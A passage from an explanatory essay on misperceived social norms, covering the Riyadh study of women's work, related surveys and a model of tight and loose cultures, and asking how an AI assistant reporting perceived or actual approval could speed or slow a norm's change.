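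Unlike a poster, an assistant can adapt its answer to the user. In the night-messages country, the true figure of 45% would reassure an employee who thinks everyone replies. But it might lead an employee who never replies, and assumed hardly anyone does, to start replying. Adding that only 30% of adults approve could prevent this, as the smile did.

### Husbands in Riyadh

The littering and energy experiments mainly told people what others did, while Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, corrected beliefs about what others approved of. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others. The men answered anonymously on their phones, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many others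 in the room agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers showed a random half of the men how the men in their session had actually answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381.

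| Outcome | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbors' support for women working | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in employment. The interview results are based on small numbers, 11 wives in one group and 2 in the other, and the husbands reported the later outcomes themselves. The job service may also account for some of the applications, since more of the men who saw the results had signed up for it. But the last row suggests that the correction lasted for months.

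Sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men whose guesses had been too low or exactly right, and fell from 30.9% to 28.2% among men who had guessed too high. This is consistent with the information working by correcting mistaken guesses, although the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant.

The men might have overstated their support, so Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. Some said directly whether they agreed with the statement about women's work, and 82% did. Others reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Comparing the average count for lists with and without the statement about women's work gave an estimate of 80% agreement.

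A second experiment is closer to what an assistant does, because it gave information to people who were making a decision. A survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job. They could interview people by phone from home or, for 20% more pay, in person at a mall. The company gave a random group of them one sentence saying that 82% of young married men in the national survey supported women working outside the home, and briefly explained what it meant. The share choosing the mall rose from 18% to 33%, and company records show that the share who turned up to work there rose from 15% to 26%.

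### Where corrections may do less

Later studies have confirmed the misperception in Saudi Arabia more often than the effect of correcting it. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh the same questions and again found that they underestimated support for women's employment. But the pattern differed markedly for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. Correcting people on one question may therefore tell them little about what others think on a closely related one.

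*Diversity and inclusion have greater support than most Americans think* (Isenberg and Brauer) found that 1,001 online participants in the United States agreed with 15 favorable statements about diversity 82% of the time on average, but guessed that only 55% of Americans would. Half of the participants were Democrats, which explains some of this gap. The gap was 13 points instead of 27 in a larger sample that matched the population's party affiliations, though that sample also saw fewer statements and used a different answer scale.

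Isenberg and Brauer then tested a correction on 723 white Americans, using a game in which they had to find the lie among three statements about public opinion. Over three rounds, some participants learned that majorities support diversity and inclusion, some learned that support was growing, and some read about life during the pandemic. Those who learned about majorities scored higher on a combined measure of inclusiveness than those who read about the pandemic, both in states that had voted for Trump and in states that had voted for Biden. Learning that support was growing had a weaker effect. Participants answered right after the game, and most of the measures were attitudes or intentions, such as whether they would confront discrimination, which are much weaker evidence than actual behavior, such as a woman going to work at a mall.

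Correcting people's beliefs about others can't do much where those beliefs are already accurate. Iversen, Barooah and colleagues, in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, questioned men and women from 903 households in rural Bangladesh and paid them for correctly predicting the most common answer in their village. About 98% approved of women helping to decide what inputs to buy for fish farming, and nearly everyone predicted this. But only 45.4% of women approved of a woman in their position working outside the home, while 62.7% predicted that approval would be the most common answer among other women. People in the majority were usually right about the village, and people in the minority tended to think that others agreed with them. Iversen and colleagues conclude that correcting beliefs would do little there.

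The study didn't test a correction, and its measure makes the errors hard to interpret. There were five possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so "agree" could have been the most common one even if fewer than half approved. The 62.7% is also a share of people who made a prediction, so it isn't directly comparable with the 45.4% who approved. But if the conclusion is right, reporting true approval won't always help the side that wants change. Women who favor outside work would learn that they have less support than they thought, and some might give up on it. The Czechs in the 60-country survey, who overestimated support for affirmative action, could react similarly.

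Opinions in these villages also changed quickly. In a related survey of about 3,500 households, men's support for women owning fish ponds rose from 51.5% to 63.6% between 2021 and 2023, while women's support for women working full-time in fish farming fell by more than 10 percentage points. An assistant that used the 2021 figures to correct people's misperceptions in 2023 would have given them a new misperception.

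### Strict and loose cultures

Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model of how such misperceptions form and fade. It compares tight cultures, which have strict norms and punish dissent, with loose ones, which tolerate it. Suppose the old norm is to answer the boss at night and the new one is to wait until morning. In each round, everyone does three things:

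1. They speak up for the new norm (x = 1), speak up for the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0).
2. They adjust their own attitude y, which runs from −1 (for the old norm) to 1 (for the new one).
3. They adjust z, their belief about the average attitude of others, on the same scale.

An employee chooses the action with the highest value of

utility = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂zx

Here b is the benefit of the new norm, c is the cost of speaking up for either norm, and k₁ and k₂ are the weights she gives to her own attitude and to what she thinks others want. So she speaks up for the new norm when b + k₁y + k₂z is greater than c, speaks up for the old one when the sum is less than −c, and otherwise says nothing.

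The model assumes that people in loose cultures give more weight to their own attitudes, and people in strict cultures to those of others. Take an employee who favors waiting (y = 0.5) but thinks that others favor replying (z = −0.4), and let b and c both be 0.2. With invented weights, the sum is

loose (k₁ = 0.7, k₂ = 0.3): 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.43

strict (k₁ = 0.3, k₂ = 0.7): 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.28 = 0.07

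She speaks up in the loose culture but not in the strict one. If anonymity or legal protection lowered her penalty to 0.05, she would speak up in the strict culture too. Her colleagues would then have some evidence that opinion had changed.

Beliefs about others change according to

new z = z + α(y − z) + β(m − z) + γb

where m is the average of the opinions people express. The first adjustment is projection, in which people assume that others think as they do. The second is learning from what others say or do, and the third is a direct response to the benefit. The model makes all three weaker in strict cultures, partly because people there have less reason to take what others say at face value.

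Misperceptions therefore last longer there. If we ignore the last term and assume that y and m have settled at the same value, half of the error in z disappears in about 7 rounds when α + β is 0.10, as it might be in a loose culture. When α + β is 0.02, it takes about 34 rounds.

People can misjudge what others think even if nobody lies or stays silent. When a new norm has benefits, some people change their minds before they change what they do, and others can't see this. In the simulations, misperceptions were larger in loose cultures, where they peaked early and then faded, but lasted longer in strict ones. They eventually disappeared in both, except when people observed only their own part of a network. How many years this would take depends on how often a subject comes up. Gavrilets and colleagues estimate that 500 rounds could be two or three months for recycling but 10 to 40 years for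 abortion.

They conclude that information, mainly about the benefits of the new norm, works best in loose cultures, while making dissent easier works best in strict ones. Such information changes attitudes quickly where people act on their own views. They also recommend publishing opinion polls, because people's beliefs about others change more slowly than their own attitudes.

The simulations didn't include a poll, however, and the formula suggests that a poll could have a large effect in a strict culture. If the employee learned that others were evenly divided, z would rise from −0.4 to 0. The sum would rise by 0.28 in the strict culture, enough to make her speak up, but by only 0.12 in the loose one. Provided that people believe the poll, the Saudi results fit this prediction better than they fit the advice to save information for loose cultures.

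The model is a theory without data of its own, and its weights for strict and loose cultures are assumptions. It is also hard to refute with a single survey. For example, a study of 55 countries found more pluralistic ignorance about climate change in looser cultures, but Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that those countries may have been studied when their pluralistic ignorance was near its peak. The model also leaves out distortion by news media and algorithms, a category that would include the influence of an AI assistant.

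### When the source is an assistant

None of these experiments used an AI assistant, so applying their results to one is an inference. People might trust an assistant more or less than a survey company, and they may ignore a figure in the middle of a long answer. The simulated agents rarely turned against a norm after one objection, but people might react differently.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an assistant could matter. Suppose 30% of people approve of night-time replies, and this share stays the same. Suppose also that people's average guess starts at 65% and, without any assistant, moves a tenth of the way toward the true figure each year. Finally, suppose an assistant that repeats the misperception halves that speed, and one that reports true approval doubles it.

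| What the assistant reports | Average guess after five years | Guess falls below 50% in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | Year 6 |
| Perceived approval, as if it were true | 57% | Year 11 |
| Personal approval | 41% | Year 3 |

A developer that follows perceived approval might never notice the delay. Each new survey would show that most people still thought others approved, so the assistant would appear well aligned. To detect the problem, the developer would have to measure personal approval too, or compare users with similar people who don't use the assistant.

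Perceived practice carries a similar risk. Telling staff that 80% of their colleagues reply at night is like covering the garage floor with litter, and the 55% who don't reply would wrongly conclude that they are unusual. If some of them started replying, the actual share would rise too, and a developer that followed message logs would pick up the change and pass it on.

Reporting what people personally approve of is the most likely of the four to weaken a norm that few people support, but it can get an employee into trouble if her boss still expects a reply. The Saudi men learned the views of people they knew, whereas she would learn little about her own office from a national figure. Social desirability bias could also make the figure wrong, and the assistant would then spread a false correction to all its users at once.

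Some people will see such corrections as helpful. The employee gets a true answer to a question she may have been afraid to ask at work, and she can decide what to do with it. In the Saudi study, men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives had only small misperceptions, so an assistant might be most useful on subjects that people avoid discussing.

Others will see interference, particularly if a foreign company's assistant weakens a custom that people value. The company can do this without saying anything false, by choosing which misperceptions to correct. For example, its assistant could volunteer that most Saudi men support women working but never mention a finding that would discourage reformers. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because it leaves the misperception in place.

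The objection is much weaker when a user has asked what people think. Withholding the 30% from her would keep her misinformed to protect a norm. Volunteering the figure to millions of users who haven't asked is closer to running a campaign. A developer that does so should apply the same rule to findings that favor tradition and those that favor change, and should check whether people who already did what most others approve of have started doing it less.
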